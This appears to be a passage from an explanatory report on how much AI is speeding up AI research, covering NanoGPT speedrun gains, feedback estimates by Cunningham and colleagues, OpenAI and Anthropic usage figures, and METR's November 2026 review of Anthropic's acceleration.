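Small changes can also add up to more than these estimates might suggest. The 82 improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun made training 33 times as fast, an average gain of about 4.4% each. Cunningham and colleagues say that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They also list an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues of only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. The speedrun shows that steady tinkering can achieve a lot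 on a fixed target, but a few of the 82 improvements may have produced most of the speedup.

### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how much AI would have to help with research for progress to accelerate without any growth in chips or human labour. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On past trends, making training twice as efficient adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, those points have to double the speed of research, so each point has to add about 15%.

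They estimate that the real figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points (1.09¹⁶ is about 4). At that rate, doubling training efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as fast instead of twice as fast. Each doubling would then take 1.35 times as long as the last, as in the simple model with r at 0.7.

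The calculation could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true feedback weaker. But 9% per point is an average, and the benefit has probably been growing. If the whole benefit came with the last eight points, each of those added 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year and research effort threefold, the threshold falls to about 8%, and the 9% average would exceed it.

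The 9% is therefore weak evidence that the feedback has not yet become self-sustaining. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation also leaves out the revenue that more capable AI earns. That money can buy more chips and data, so progress could accelerate even if better software alone wouldn't be enough.

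### How much research AI does now

OpenAI's researchers have quickly taken up AI agents, according to the company's figures. Before June, the agents did less total work than the humans. By mid-August 2026, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that spending had risen steeply from late July and guessed that staff had just gained access to Astra. If so, a better model led researchers to hand over much more work.

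eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that these numbers measure how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many people the agents could replace, so they don't mean that OpenAI has four times as many researchers. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents also did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, partly because experiments need computing power.

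Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

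To produce the 26% figure, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. A model may be a poor judge of its own contribution, although a consistent bias would affect the trend less than the figure itself. The share of tasks is also a poor measure of speed. If 26% of the work took no time and nothing else changed, the whole would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

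Anthropic believed in August that AI had made research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast, according to a company report summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

### METR's review of Anthropic

The best evidence so far came out on 5 November 2026, after METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewing its staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that, on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times.

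METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research, but stressed that this was uncertain. It found that faster growth in computing did not explain the change. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is compatible with Anthropic's August report, although one compares progress with an earlier period and the other with research without AI.

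Some employees gave much higher estimates, saying in informal polls in October that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR had warned in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. But even if a researcher is right that one task now takes a twelfth of the time, the whole project could still move only twice as fast because other work remains slow, just as an instant proposer barely speeds up a loop with slow tests.

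The review has serious limits. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also says that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who defended the cuts by saying that the details could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

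### One jump in speed or many?

The case for rapid acceleration is much stronger after the November review than it was in the spring. *Over eight months of progress in two* argued that Anthropic had made about half a year's normal progress in two months with Claude Mythos Preview, and that this might be the start of a faster trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, replied that this was a single data point, possibly the result of an unusually large training run that the company couldn't keep repeating. METR's data, however, cover a full year, and faster growth in computing doesn't explain them.

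Most of the speed-up came from AI helping human researchers, according to Globaia's summary of the review. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers saw "signs of life". If assistance alone can nearly double the pace, taking people out of the slowest steps could plausibly add much more. METR thought the pace could rise further by default.

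AI tools could double the pace of research once without making it keep accelerating. Progress would jump to twice its old speed, then slow as ideas became harder to find, unless the laboratory kept adding people and chips. One year of data can't distinguish this from the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. Telling them apart would require checking whether a later generation of models raises the pace again, after allowing for the growth in computing and staff.

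Progress has also sped up before, for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when laboratories began to train models to reason at length. This new method could raise the pace without AI doing much of the research. METR likewise thought that causes other than AI assistance had played a large role in progress in late 2025.

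Computing may also become a tighter limit. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition in the United States led to at least 20 data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. A laboratory that can't get enough chips has to rely more on AI labour to replace experiments, and nobody has managed to measure how far it can do so.

Even a real acceleration might be narrow. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence in every field. AI systems improve fastest on tasks where a program can check their work, as in autoresearch, and they may keep improving on those without getting much better at tasks that are hard to score. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. But they point out that a system built only to raise benchmark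 scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything else.
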